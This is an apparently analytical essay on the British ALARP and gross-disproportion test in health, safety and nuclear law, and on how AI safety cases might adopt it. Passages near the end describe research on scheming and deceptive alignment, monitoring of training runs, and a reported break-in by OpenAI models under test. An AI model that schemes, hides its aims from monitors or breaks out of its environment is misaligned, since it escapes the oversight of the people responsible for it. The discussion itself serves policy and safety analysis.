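No statute or court has fixed the disproportion factor, and HSE has no formula for it. The duty-holder has to argue for a figure in light of the circumstances. Inspectors start from the numbers HSE gave in evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE suggested that a measure to protect workers could cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion became gross. For members of the public, it suggested a factor of 2 if the risk was low and 10 if it was high. HSE's inspectors of chemical works and other hazardous installations adopted similar rules of thumb.

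Other sources go outside this range. In its checklist, HSE says only that factors start above 1. Slides from a pipeline operators' meeting, published by UKOPA (2006), suggest that factors are rarely above about 30. The choice of factor can easily decide whether a measure is required. An AI safeguard that cost five times its benefit would be compulsory with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 3.

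HSE's view that the disproportion factor should rise with the risk rests partly on Lord Justice Tucker's remark in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The remark does not strictly require a rising factor, because even with a constant factor of 3, a duty-holder facing ten times the risk would have to spend up to ten times as much to remove it. Under HSE's rules of thumb, by contrast, a company would have to spend up to £2,000 to remove a low risk to the public if the benefit was worth £1,000. If the risk were high and the benefit ten times as large, the company would have to spend up to £100,000, fifty times as much. HSE acknowledges that no authoritative case supports raising the factor in this way.

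Society dislikes one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one person each, and HSE also thinks the judgement of what counts as gross disproportion should reflect that. Radov and colleagues, who criticise much else about the factors, accept that demanding more as a risk approaches the upper limit is reasonable. Otherwise a company just inside the limit would face the same test as one whose risk was trivial, while a company just outside it would have to stop altogether.

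HSE also argues that a higher factor makes up for errors in the estimates, which lead to more deaths when the risk is large. But HSE adds in a footnote that uncertainty is usually greatest for events that are unlikely but very severe. Their yearly risk can look small because they are so unlikely, so a factor based only on the size of the risk would add the least protection where the estimates were worst. HSE partly avoids this by also considering how bad the consequences would be. An AI regulator would have to do the same, since a model that might start a pandemic poses this sort of risk.

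### An explosion at a chemical plant

HSE's checklist includes a worked example of how much a company should have to spend to eliminate a risk. A process at a chemical plant could explode, killing 20 people, permanently injuring 40, seriously injuring 100 and slightly injuring 200. Analysts put the chance of this at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

If the explosion would certainly kill a particular worker, that worker's yearly risk of dying from it is 1 in 100,000. This risk is in the tolerable band, so comparing costs and benefits is appropriate. For the deaths, the calculation is 20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684. The other lines are calculated in the same way.

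| Harm | People | Value for each person (2003) | Value of eliminating the risk for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

On these values, the explosion would do about £37 million of harm. The total is small because the chance of an explosion during the life of the plant is only 1 in 4,000.

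HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here and would expect the company to justify a lower one. Ten times the benefit is about £93,000, roughly the most the company could reasonably have to spend over the 25 years. A £50,000 system that would eliminate the risk costs 5.4 times the benefit, so the company must install it.

Suppose instead that the system would only halve the risk. The benefit falls to about £4,640 and the ratio rises to 10.8, which exceeds the limit, but HSE would probably not accept this as a reason to refuse the system. It warns that the figures in such an analysis can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the limit by less than that is not a compelling reason to refuse. The company would have to show that its estimates were already cautious, for example that 1 in 100,000 was the highest plausible frequency.

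The example also omits some benefits. HSE lets duty-holders count the avoided cost of evacuation, emergency services and decontamination, but its own sum includes only casualties. In 2004, industry commenters pointed out that clean-up costs were missing and asked HSE to be more specific about which benefits to count (UKOPA, 2025). With those costs included, the cost at which the company could refuse would be higher than £93,000.

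### Whether the calculation can argue safety away

The danger is that a company will use cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving out safety measures. The company usually supplies the estimates, and a small change to one of them can save it a lot of money. If the chemical company put the chance of an explosion at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the most it might have to spend would fall from £93,000 to £9,300.

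The same problem would be far worse for AI. If a model had a 1 in ten million chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' specimen safety case, the expected deaths would be valued at £134 a year using the 2003 figure. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend only about £1,300 a year to eliminate the risk. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, that would rise to £1.3 million a year. A chemical company can at least base its estimate on the failure rates of valves and tanks, but an AI developer has no comparable record for an event that has never happened.

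HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis can never be the only argument. A company cannot use one to avoid relevant good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. It also cannot use one to escape a statutory duty, justify an intolerable risk or excuse obviously poor engineering. When the likelihood of an accident is very uncertain, HSE gives more weight to how bad the accident would be.

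HSE has not always followed the cost-benefit calculation. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Few people died in adventure activities, and the authorities normally required licences only for much more dangerous work, such as making explosives. But a public consultation showed that people wanted providers to meet a very high standard of care with children, and a licensing system began in 1996. HSE cites this as a case in which society's concerns outweighed both the individual risk and the balance of costs and benefits.

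The reply works best for industries that already have good practice, because a company must meet that standard before it can argue about cost. A new industry may have no such standard, so the calculation has more influence. The upper limit on risk remains, but a company that underestimates the chance of an accident will also underestimate how close it is to the limit. The public would then depend mainly on an inspector who knew enough to challenge the estimate.

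The nuclear industry shows how the method works when inspectors have that knowledge and can draw on a large body of codes and standards. Radov and colleagues interviewed inspectors and the companies they regulate, and found that they very rarely compared costs and benefits explicitly. Compliance with good practice settled most questions. Many inspectors seemed unaware of the factors of 2 to 10, and the interviews revealed only one case where anyone had used a factor. Inspectors thought it was up to companies to raise the subject of cost, and companies did so only when they felt very strongly. Radov and colleagues were therefore more worried that the word "gross" was leading companies to spend too much on safety than that companies were using cost arguments to avoid safety measures.

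## Whether the disproportion must be gross

How much a duty-holder must spend on safety depends on whether the disproportion must be gross. Lawyers disagree about whether the statute requires this, and the government has promised to settle the matter for the nuclear industry.

Suppose the AI developer's filter still averts £1.5 million of harm a year but now costs £4.5 million a year to run, three times its benefit. If costs and benefits only have to balance, the developer can leave the filter out. If the disproportion must be gross, the developer has to install the filter under HSE's disproportion factor of 10 for a high risk to the public, but not under the factor of 2 for a low risk.

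The best-known statement of the plain balance comes from American negligence law. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He called the probability of an accident P, the loss it would cause L, and the burden of the precaution B. The owner was careless if

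**B < P × L**

HSE's rule, written in the same way with D for the disproportion factor, requires the precaution if

**B ≤ D × P × L**

where P × L is the expected loss that the precaution would remove. The Hand formula is roughly the British test with D set at 1.

English negligence law also has no multiplier. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), the judge told employers to weigh the likelihood and consequences of an injury against the expense and inconvenience of preventing it. So an English employer can be held to an unweighted balance when a worker sues for negligence and, if *Edwards* is right, to one weighted towards safety when a statutory duty applies "so far as is reasonably practicable".

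### Marshall v Gotham and Baker v Quantum

The House of Lords considered the phrase in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), five years after *Edwards*, and ruled for the mine owner. A man had died in a gypsum mine when the roof fell because of slickenside, a smooth slip in the rock much like the one that killed Joseph Edwards. Slickenside was very rare in that mine, and props might not have held the roof anyway.

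Lord Reid put the test differently from Lord Justice Asquith. He said that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances, and that a court should not lightly decide that it is unreasonable, because lives may be at stake. Both sides of the present argument can cite him, since a test of unreasonableness sounds like a plain balance, but under his warning about lives the court should lean towards safety.

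Serious doubt began with the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, at 15, and for 18 years the noise around her was about 85 decibels. An official code of practice set the limit at 90 for an eight-hour day. She lost a little of her hearing and sued in negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The trial judge dismissed her claim, which he would have valued at £5,000. The Court of Appeal found for her, holding that employers should have provided ear protectors by January 1978. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two.

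Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" (paragraph 84, quoted by the solicitor Lloyd Nail in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, 2025). He meant that the test adds something to the text of the Act, because Parliament required employers to do what was reasonably practicable and did not use the word "gross".

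Nail attributes the remark to the court, but Lord Mance introduced it with the words "in my view". Lord Saville agreed with his judgment. Lord Dyson, the third judge in the majority for the employers, wrote his own judgment, so the claim that the majority rejected "gross" is true only if he rejected it too.

The decision also depended little on the remark. Later courts must follow the reasoning that a decision depends on, but can depart from other comments in the judgment. According to the Supreme Court's summary, the employers won because a reasonable employer could rely on the official code until the late 1980s, and because courts must judge what is "safe" and what is "reasonably practicable" by the knowledge and standards of the time. Neither reason depends on how far the cost of ear protectors exceeded their benefit. The two dissenting judges thought employers could have provided them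 "at not inordinate cost".

*Baker* was a claim for damages under an older statute, so it doesn't directly decide what the criminal duties in the 1974 Act require. But those duties use the same phrase, and Lord Mance objected to adding words to it, so a defendant could fairly argue that his objection applies to them too. The defendant could add that courts tend to read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. The prosecutor would reply that *Edwards* has guided courts and inspectors since 1949, and that HSE still trains its staff to apply it. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that some lawyers think the remark is binding and others do not.

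If Lord Mance is right, the change would be substantial. The majority held that the Factories Act was no stricter than negligence law on the points in dispute. If courts read the 1974 Act the same way, it would impose roughly the negligence standard, but with criminal penalties, and the defendant would have to prove that it did enough.

*Baker* was less favourable to two of the companies, Meridian and Pretty Polly. They understood the danger better than the average firm by early 1983, so the court dated their potential liability from the start of 1985, five years before the other employers'. An AI developer whose own tests reveal a danger that its industry's code does not cover would be in a similar position.

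### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

In 2025 the government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on why Britain had become the most expensive country for building nuclear projects. Its final report, published that November, made 47 recommendations. Fingleton thought inspectors and companies had come to emphasise "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable", so they kept demanding lower risks even when the benefit was negligible.

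Four of his examples come with figures.

The first is a radiation dose target set by ONR, the nuclear regulator. If the dose to the public is below 0.02 millisieverts a year, ONR's inspectors need not press for further safety measures. ONR calculates this figure by dividing HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million a year by the standard estimate that each sievert adds 5 per cent to a person's risk of fatal cancer. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, which is 135 times the target. One transatlantic flight gives four times the target. ONR lowered its dose targets in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had not changed much.

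The second and third examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for approval in Britain. Some inspectors objected to how high the plant would lift its spent fuel, and cited a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a reactor of a very different type. One alternative they discussed needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original design after a lot of delay and expense. The designers also added high-efficiency air filters to two exhaust systems, which according to Fingleton reduced the radiation dose by an amount equal to one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

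In the fourth example, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection in a new building. The approach saved about £94 million and nine months.

These examples are good evidence that the industry spends too much on some risks, but weaker evidence that the word "gross" is the cause. Fingleton himself calls the alternatives to the high fuel lift "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test, properly applied, would have excused the designers from building them. The Atomic Weapons Establishment made its saving under the existing test. The dose target concerns when inspectors should stop asking, which is a matter of tolerability.

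The existing test probably wouldn't have required the air filters either. If the dose limit is the public one, 1 millisievert a year, the filters cut a person's yearly dose by 0.0001 millisieverts, and so cut the risk of a fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million. At HSE's checklist value for preventing a death, doubled for cancer, that reduction is worth a little over a penny a year per person. Even if 100,000 people lived close enough to get the full benefit, and the disproportion factor were 10, the operator would have had to spend no more than about £13,000 a year. Fingleton doesn't give the price of the filters, but he calls them expensive.

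The test helps only if someone does this calculation, and Fingleton found that companies rarely do. Most defend their decisions with qualitative arguments. They also tend to think that adding another safety measure is less trouble than arguing with the regulator, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2025) agrees that they don't often challenge its decisions. The word "gross" may do some harm even when nobody does the calculation. A company that knows it must prove gross disproportion, but doesn't know how much disproportion counts as gross, may decide to pay for the measure. This fits what Radov and colleagues suspected in 2016, but neither study isolates the effect of the word.

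Fingleton also says that the industry uses a disproportion factor of 10 for a proposed plant that only just meets ONR's basic safety level, the minimum that ONR expects of a new plant. The factor falls to 1 if the plant already meets ONR's safety objective, such as the 0.02 millisievert target. The test is then a plain balance of cost against benefit, and a company could refuse a measure costing three times its benefit. Removing the word "gross" would therefore make the most difference to the riskier plants.

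His eighth recommendation is to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, using secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers Parliament has already given them. Courts and regulators would consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, and how many people it could hurt and how badly. They would also weigh the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, any official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a "desirable activity". The last factor closely follows the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts consider it in negligence claims. The law firm Burges Salmon had proposed essentially the same test to the taskforce, according to Nail, who works there.

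Unlike the Hand formula, the proposal lists what to consider without specifying how much each factor should weigh, so nobody could tell from the list whether the developer with the £4.5 million filter had to install it. A regulator could still insist on the filter for a risk that might kill thousands, and the developer could reply that paying three times the benefit is disproportionate by any ordinary meaning of the word. The proposal would settle whether the disproportion must be gross but leave the courts to work out what "proportionate" means.

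### What the government has done

Two days after the taskforce reported, the UK government published *Ways of Working* (2025), drawn up with the nuclear industry and its regulators. It sets out an overarching principle and nine supporting ones, including that companies and regulators should start talking early, keep an open mind about how a company proves its case, respect previous decisions, and agree on when they have enough evidence. The principles add no new requirements and do not change the test. However, *Ways of Working* does state that a regulator judging whether a duty-holder has met the ALARP duty counts only the risk and sacrifice of the duty-holder's own business.

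The government's full response came in March 2026. In *Building our nuclear nation* (UK government, 2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers can tell what it means in practice. That could mean keeping the word "grossly" and explaining it, whereas Fingleton wanted to remove it. But in an annex, they also promised to clarify "the legal definition of proportionality", taking account of his suggestions, which could mean removing the word.

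Ministers have also promised that the new definition will not reduce the protection of workers or the public. This is hard to reconcile with replacing "gross". If the law now requires a measure that costs three times its benefit, and the new definition does not, someone loses that protection. The promise makes sense if the definition only stops companies from doing more than the law already requires, as they do in most of Fingleton's examples.

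The reach of the change is also unclear. Fingleton wanted to amend the meaning of the 1974 Act, which covers every industry. Ministers have mostly spoken of nuclear employers, and in their statement to Parliament, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), they promise to clarify how proportionality should work "in nuclear". In *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), 39 Essex Chambers, a group of barristers, warn that the recommendation could affect all high-hazard industries under the Act. They also think that the planned Nuclear Regulation Bill may have to amend the Act or create a new power, because the cases conflict.

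| Step | Legal effect | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| "So far as is reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act, as *Edwards* interprets it | Current law, with Lord Mance's doubt unresolved | In force |
| *Ways of Working* | Guidance, with no new requirements | Published November 2025 |
| Expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk | Advice that regulators will use in their guidance | Due by June 2026 |
| Legal definition of proportionality or gross disproportion | Promised secondary legislation | Consultation due in summer 2026, final changes by the end of 2026 |
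| ONR's revised Safety Assessment Principles | Guidance for inspectors | Due in December 2026 |
| Nuclear Regulation Bill | None until Parliament passes it | Announced in May 2026, not introduced by 28 July |

Fingleton wanted the government to define tolerable risk, the regulators to revise their guidance and ministers to propose the legislation, all by June 2026. The government kept that date only for the expert panel. In June the energy minister, Michael Shanks, wrote in a parliamentary answer, *Nuclear Power* (2026), that he expected all the reforms to be complete by the end of 2027. At the end of July, 39 Essex Chambers were still discussing the new test as something Parliament or ministers might enact, so the legislation was late by Fingleton's timetable, though not yet by the government's.

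The panel is considering whether ministers should direct ONR to treat any risk in the broadly acceptable band as ALARP, unless there are compelling reasons not to. This may matter more than the definition of "gross", because it would stop most arguments about very small risks without anyone having to decide what the word means. This direction would apply only to nuclear sites, because the government has told the panel not to change HSE's bands for other industries.

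### Whether to keep the word

HSE argues for a margin in favour of safety on the grounds that risk estimates are often wrong, sometimes by a factor of three or more. If the developer's filter really averts £4.5 million of harm instead of £1.5 million, it is worth its price. But an equal error in the other direction would mean the filter averts only £500,000 and the developer wastes £4 million a year. Errors alone don't justify favouring safety, but they do if companies tend to underestimate risk, or if underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it, as many people would say when the damage is a death.

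A developer is likely to underestimate the harm a measure would avert, because it makes the estimate and pays for the measure while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose a filter costs £1.4 million and averts £1.5 million of harm. Under a plain balance of cost against harm, the developer could avoid buying it by lowering its estimate of the harm by 7 per cent, which nobody outside the company would notice. If the cost had to exceed 10 times the harm averted before the developer could refuse the filter, it would have to claim that the filter averts less than £140,000 of harm, which an inspector is much more likely to spot.

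Fingleton replies that nuclear companies have the opposite bias. Many are near-monopolies with little financial reason to cut costs or resist a regulator. Their engineers also build caution into the estimates. *Ways of Working* warns that assessments of very unlikely accidents can accumulate safety margins and conservative assumptions at every stage. A company that doubles its estimate of the risk to be careful, and then has to spend ten times the estimated benefit, may spend twenty times what the measure is worth. Critics of "gross" would prefer an honest estimate of the risk and a direct comparison of cost with benefit.

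Fingleton also points out that other countries do not use gross disproportion and the international body on radiation protection refers only to "proportionate" decisions. Tom Greatrex of the Nuclear Industry Association, which represents nuclear companies, welcomed the plan to update what he called "50-year old frameworks for proportional regulation".

Opponents of the reforms mostly defend caution in general, not the word "gross". *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), from 39 Essex Chambers, argues that British nuclear regulation has always applied proportionality cautiously because a failure could be catastrophic. If the government treats caution as inefficiency, it argues, that changes the starting point from which regulators judge what is proportionate. The campaign group Stop Sizewell C said in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that ONR is generally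 proportionate already. In *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026), Salisbury CND quotes Sophie Bolt of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, who says the present rules exist because of the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

The argument from bias seems the best one for keeping "gross", and it is strongest where companies profit from underestimating a risk. If Fingleton is right about nuclear companies' incentives, the argument is weaker in nuclear power than almost anywhere else.

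### Nuclear regulation as a model for AI

Leading AI developers compete to release models, and safeguards that delay a release or make a model less useful cost them money directly. They have few established standards and no long tradition of adding safety margins to their estimates. In these respects they are more like the company that shaves 7 per cent off its estimate than like the nuclear companies Fingleton describes. Much of his case against "gross" therefore doesn't apply to them.

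Advocates of AI regulation will have to make that argument explicitly. If they say only that Britain should regulate AI as it regulates nuclear power, opponents can reply that the government considers nuclear regulation slow and overly cautious. Developers could also ask why they should have to prove gross disproportion if reactor operators no longer do.

If Parliament used "so far as is reasonably practicable" in an AI bill without defining it, a developer would rely on Lord Mance, the prosecutor would rely on *Edwards*, and it might take years for a case to reach the Supreme Court. A bill that defined the phrase by reference to the 1974 Act might also adopt whatever definition ministers wrote to speed up the building of power stations. Advocates who want a margin in favour of safety should ask Parliament to put "grossly disproportionate" in the AI bill itself.

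Even then, the word would correct only moderate errors, and not a thousandfold mistake about the chance of a catastrophe.

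## What AI safety writers propose to take from the test

Writers on AI safety have borrowed ALARP without settling the lawyers' dispute about the word "gross". *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as balancing a measure's safety benefit against its cost. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines it as reducing risk until going further becomes "disproportionate". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps the full phrase "grossly disproportionate". If a filter costs three times its benefit, a developer could leave it out under Khlaaf and colleagues' description but might have to install it under Feakins and colleagues'.

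Engineers could use the ALARP standard ("as low as reasonably practicable") to choose safeguards for AI. A developer could make it the main claim of a safety case, by arguing that its model's remaining risk meets the standard. Parliament could also make it a legal duty. A developer that broke that duty would answer to a court, whereas an engineer who wrongly leaves out a safeguard answers to a manager. Khlaaf and colleagues write about choosing safeguards and Feakins and colleagues write about safety cases, but neither group drafts a legal duty.

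### Choosing safeguards for Codex

The engineering use goes back at least to 2022, when Khlaaf and colleagues assessed the risks of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. They first tested what Codex could do, because nobody yet understood the abilities of such models well. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four, and it was far from able to turn the requirements for an aircraft into software.

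They then graded each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and used the combined grade to reach a decision.

| Grade | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop and fix at once |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: senior managers accept or reject the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management review |
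| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

One hazard was that somebody would use Codex to help build a weapons system. The team graded this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. Limits on the rate of requests and on some kinds of code brought the grade down to 3E. Both grades lead to the same decision, so OpenAI had no reason under the table to impose the limits. Under ALARP it would have a reason if the limits cost little enough, and Khlaaf and colleagues recommend ALARP as the basis for choosing safeguards. They don't rank the safeguards because costs differ between systems.

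The team gave a worse grade, 2B, to the risk that Codex would continue a programmer's faulty code with more faults. A grade of 2B meant stopping at once. Security scanning, targeted training and better documentation brought the grade to 2C, at which senior managers could accept the risk.

The analysis is now mostly of historical interest. The grade for weapons depended on Codex's weakness, so it would not carry over to a stronger model. The severity scale also gives one death and a million deaths the same top grade, grade 1, which makes it too coarse for the catastrophic risks that concern later writers.

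### What "safe enough" means in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues do not prescribe the main claim of a safety case. They write that a regulator would normally choose it, though a developer could do so if reviewers checked the choice. Their example uses a fixed numerical limit.

Buhl and colleagues mention ALARP as part of an arrangement common in other industries, citing *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The arrangement matches HSE's three bands, with ALARP applying to the middle one. Buhl and colleagues neither recommend nor reject it for frontier AI. They expect early safety cases to rest on a simple claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk, or on limits to its capabilities instead of its risk. Later ones should measure the risk directly.

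ALARP adds little while a developer can argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm. If the model can't help anyone make a virus, filtering questions about viruses removes no risk. The test starts to matter when the model could help and the developer relies on safeguards to prevent it, because someone then has to decide whether another layer of filtering is worth its cost. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to come to rely on safeguards in this way if capabilities keep growing.

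A fixed risk limit leaves open whether a developer must reduce risk further after meeting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes mitigation as reducing risk until "acceptability is reached". Taken literally, that description would let a developer stop at the limit.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, also leave the standard open. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The University of York group wants a single safety case to cover a model, the system around it and its effects on people. The case includes the claims that the benefits, the "tolerable residual risk" and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected, and that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its working life.

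Habli and colleagues ask for "proportionate" risk reduction, in a wider sense than in British safety law. They also ask whether making a system safer would unjustifiably compromise values such as fairness and autonomy, and they want the people affected, or their representatives, to take part in deciding. If a developer could catch more would-be bioterrorists by having its staff read users' private conversations, the British test would count the staff's wages as a sacrifice. Habli and colleagues would also weigh the users' loss of privacy.

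One of their examples shows how much an open standard leaves undecided. A machine learning system recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The original system recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. When the researchers retrained it with a penalty for large changes, the figure fell to 8 per cent. They call this much closer to what clinicians do but don't say whether it is close enough. Under ALARP, the developer would have to ask what it would cost to get from 8 per cent towards 3.

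### Starting before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues, also at York, do use ALARP. They criticise most existing work on safety cases for frontier AI, including that of Buhl and colleagues, for borrowing the name and basic idea from safety engineering but few of its methods. They argue that the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which supporters cite, is a good reason to use them for AI only if AI developers also adopt those industries' techniques.

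Their main complaint is that safety cases for AI start too late. Developers typically test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers test too, but they consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. An AI developer working this way would begin before training, perhaps by deciding which information about weapons to remove from the training data, or whether to risk a design that obscures the model's reasoning. The developer would then keep updating the safety case until it retired the model.

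This criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend building the safety case during development and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss this briefly. The criticism fits better with a 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and others, which focuses on deployment decisions. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also supports it. The OpenAI models responsible were being tested at the time, so a safety case written for their release would have come too late.

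Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, and this objection is harder to answer. Khlaaf and colleagues had to test Codex before they could assess its risks. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety may be one of the hardest objectives, given how developers build frontier models. But a developer usually has an earlier model to learn from and can choose the training data in advance.

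Feakins and colleagues recommend that a developer remove a hazard if possible, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe and record the risk that remains. They apply this procedure to the danger that a model will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer can train the model on people's ratings of its answers, but some harmful answers will still get through. The developer therefore adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

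ALARP sets the point at which a developer may stop reducing risk and release the model with some risk left. Feakins and colleagues introduce the principle partly because an existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, and without ALARP even a negligible chance of catastrophe would rule out any release.

Feakins and colleagues also cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. (A scheming model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend.) They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. To show that this risk was ALARP, the developer would also need to know what the next safeguard would cost and how much of the remaining scheming it would remove.

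### The worked safety case

Feakins and colleagues present their own example in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to the evidence for them. The top claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram then lists two events that could make this claim false. The first is that the model helps someone make weapons of the kinds above, and the second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while hiding different aims. Feakins and colleagues say the second hazard is less certainly defined.

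For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. It supports them with published research, including work on filtering training data, classifiers that block attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and monitoring models for deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues want readers to be able to question each link, and they mark the claims that need a separate argument about how confident the developer is.

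The example is a useful plan for organising evidence, but it isn't yet an ALARP argument. Its top claim, that the system does not lead to catastrophe, is absolute. Feakins and colleagues also write of controlling hazards "as thoroughly as possible", which resembles the stricter British duty to do whatever is practicable regardless of cost. Their remarks about gross disproportion set a third standard.

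A developer could turn the example into an ALARP argument by changing the top claim and listing the safeguards it rejected, with what each would have cost and how much risk each would have removed. The list is needed because evidence that the chosen safeguards work doesn't show that the developer was entitled to leave out the others.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Feakins and colleagues make the "risk owner", or duty-holder, responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In Khlaaf and colleagues' table, senior managers make a similar choice. Feakins and colleagues also say that regulators and users need to decide how much risk they will tolerate, but don't explain what happens when a regulator disagrees with the risk owner.

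In British law, the duty-holder is the first to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but having accepted it is not a defence. If the 1974 Act applied to a developer, section 40 would still require the developer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A signed decision to accept the risk would at least show that someone had considered it, which the National Coal Board could not show in *Edwards*, but the managers' sincere belief that the risk was acceptable would not be enough.

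The phrase "risk owner" obscures who would bear the risk from AI. The developer's managers would accept the risk, but most of the people a pandemic might kill have no connection with the company and have not agreed to it.

Feakins and colleagues want the developer to document each step, partly so that others can see what it did. Those records would help the developer in court, especially if they covered the safeguards it rejected. Their procedure is therefore compatible with the British burden of proof, as long as a decision to "accept" a risk is not treated as final.

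### Too rigorous and too lax

The literature on self-driving cars contains a more basic objection, that ALARP may be both too rigorous and too lax for an immature technology.

The "reasonably practicable" test may be too rigorous for AI because researchers keep proposing new safeguards, many of them unproven, and a developer would have to consider each plausible one and justify any it leaves out. A small company might spend more on these justifications than on safety. This is less of a worry for frontier AI because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, only a handful of relatively rich companies develop such models.

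The test may be too lax because an immature technology may not have any good safeguards. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic. The best available filter halves the chance, and nobody has invented anything else that works. Once the developer installs the filter, the remaining risk of 1 in 2,000 a year is as low as reasonably practicable, unless withholding the model also counts as a safety measure. In an older industry, a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable would usually be much smaller.

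A tolerability limit would deal with this. With the filter, the model's risk of 1 in 2,000 a year would exceed even HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for major accidents at chemical works. Buhl and colleagues describe a three-part arrangement that includes such a limit. Feakins and colleagues mention setting an acceptable level of risk but do not propose one. Applying ALARP to AI without a limit would leave out half of the British system, and the limit matters most when safeguards are poor.

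### What OpenAI asks of itself

OpenAI has begun to bring safety cases into training, much as Feakins and colleagues wanted. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because the complexity added by each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

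According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating at tasks, and to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, by attacking them. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what models do. Live monitoring should alert someone and pause a run before it leads to harm. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to deployment.

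Most of these are steps for a developer to take, and a developer that had taken them all could still ask whether it should do more. For example, OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning that they miss few dangerous actions. Suppose one monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions, and another catches 99.9 per cent but costs twice as much. Asking for high recall does not settle which one the developer should buy, but ALARP would give it a way to decide.

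OpenAI's wider standard is whether its safeguards are sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage from research to public release, in which OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

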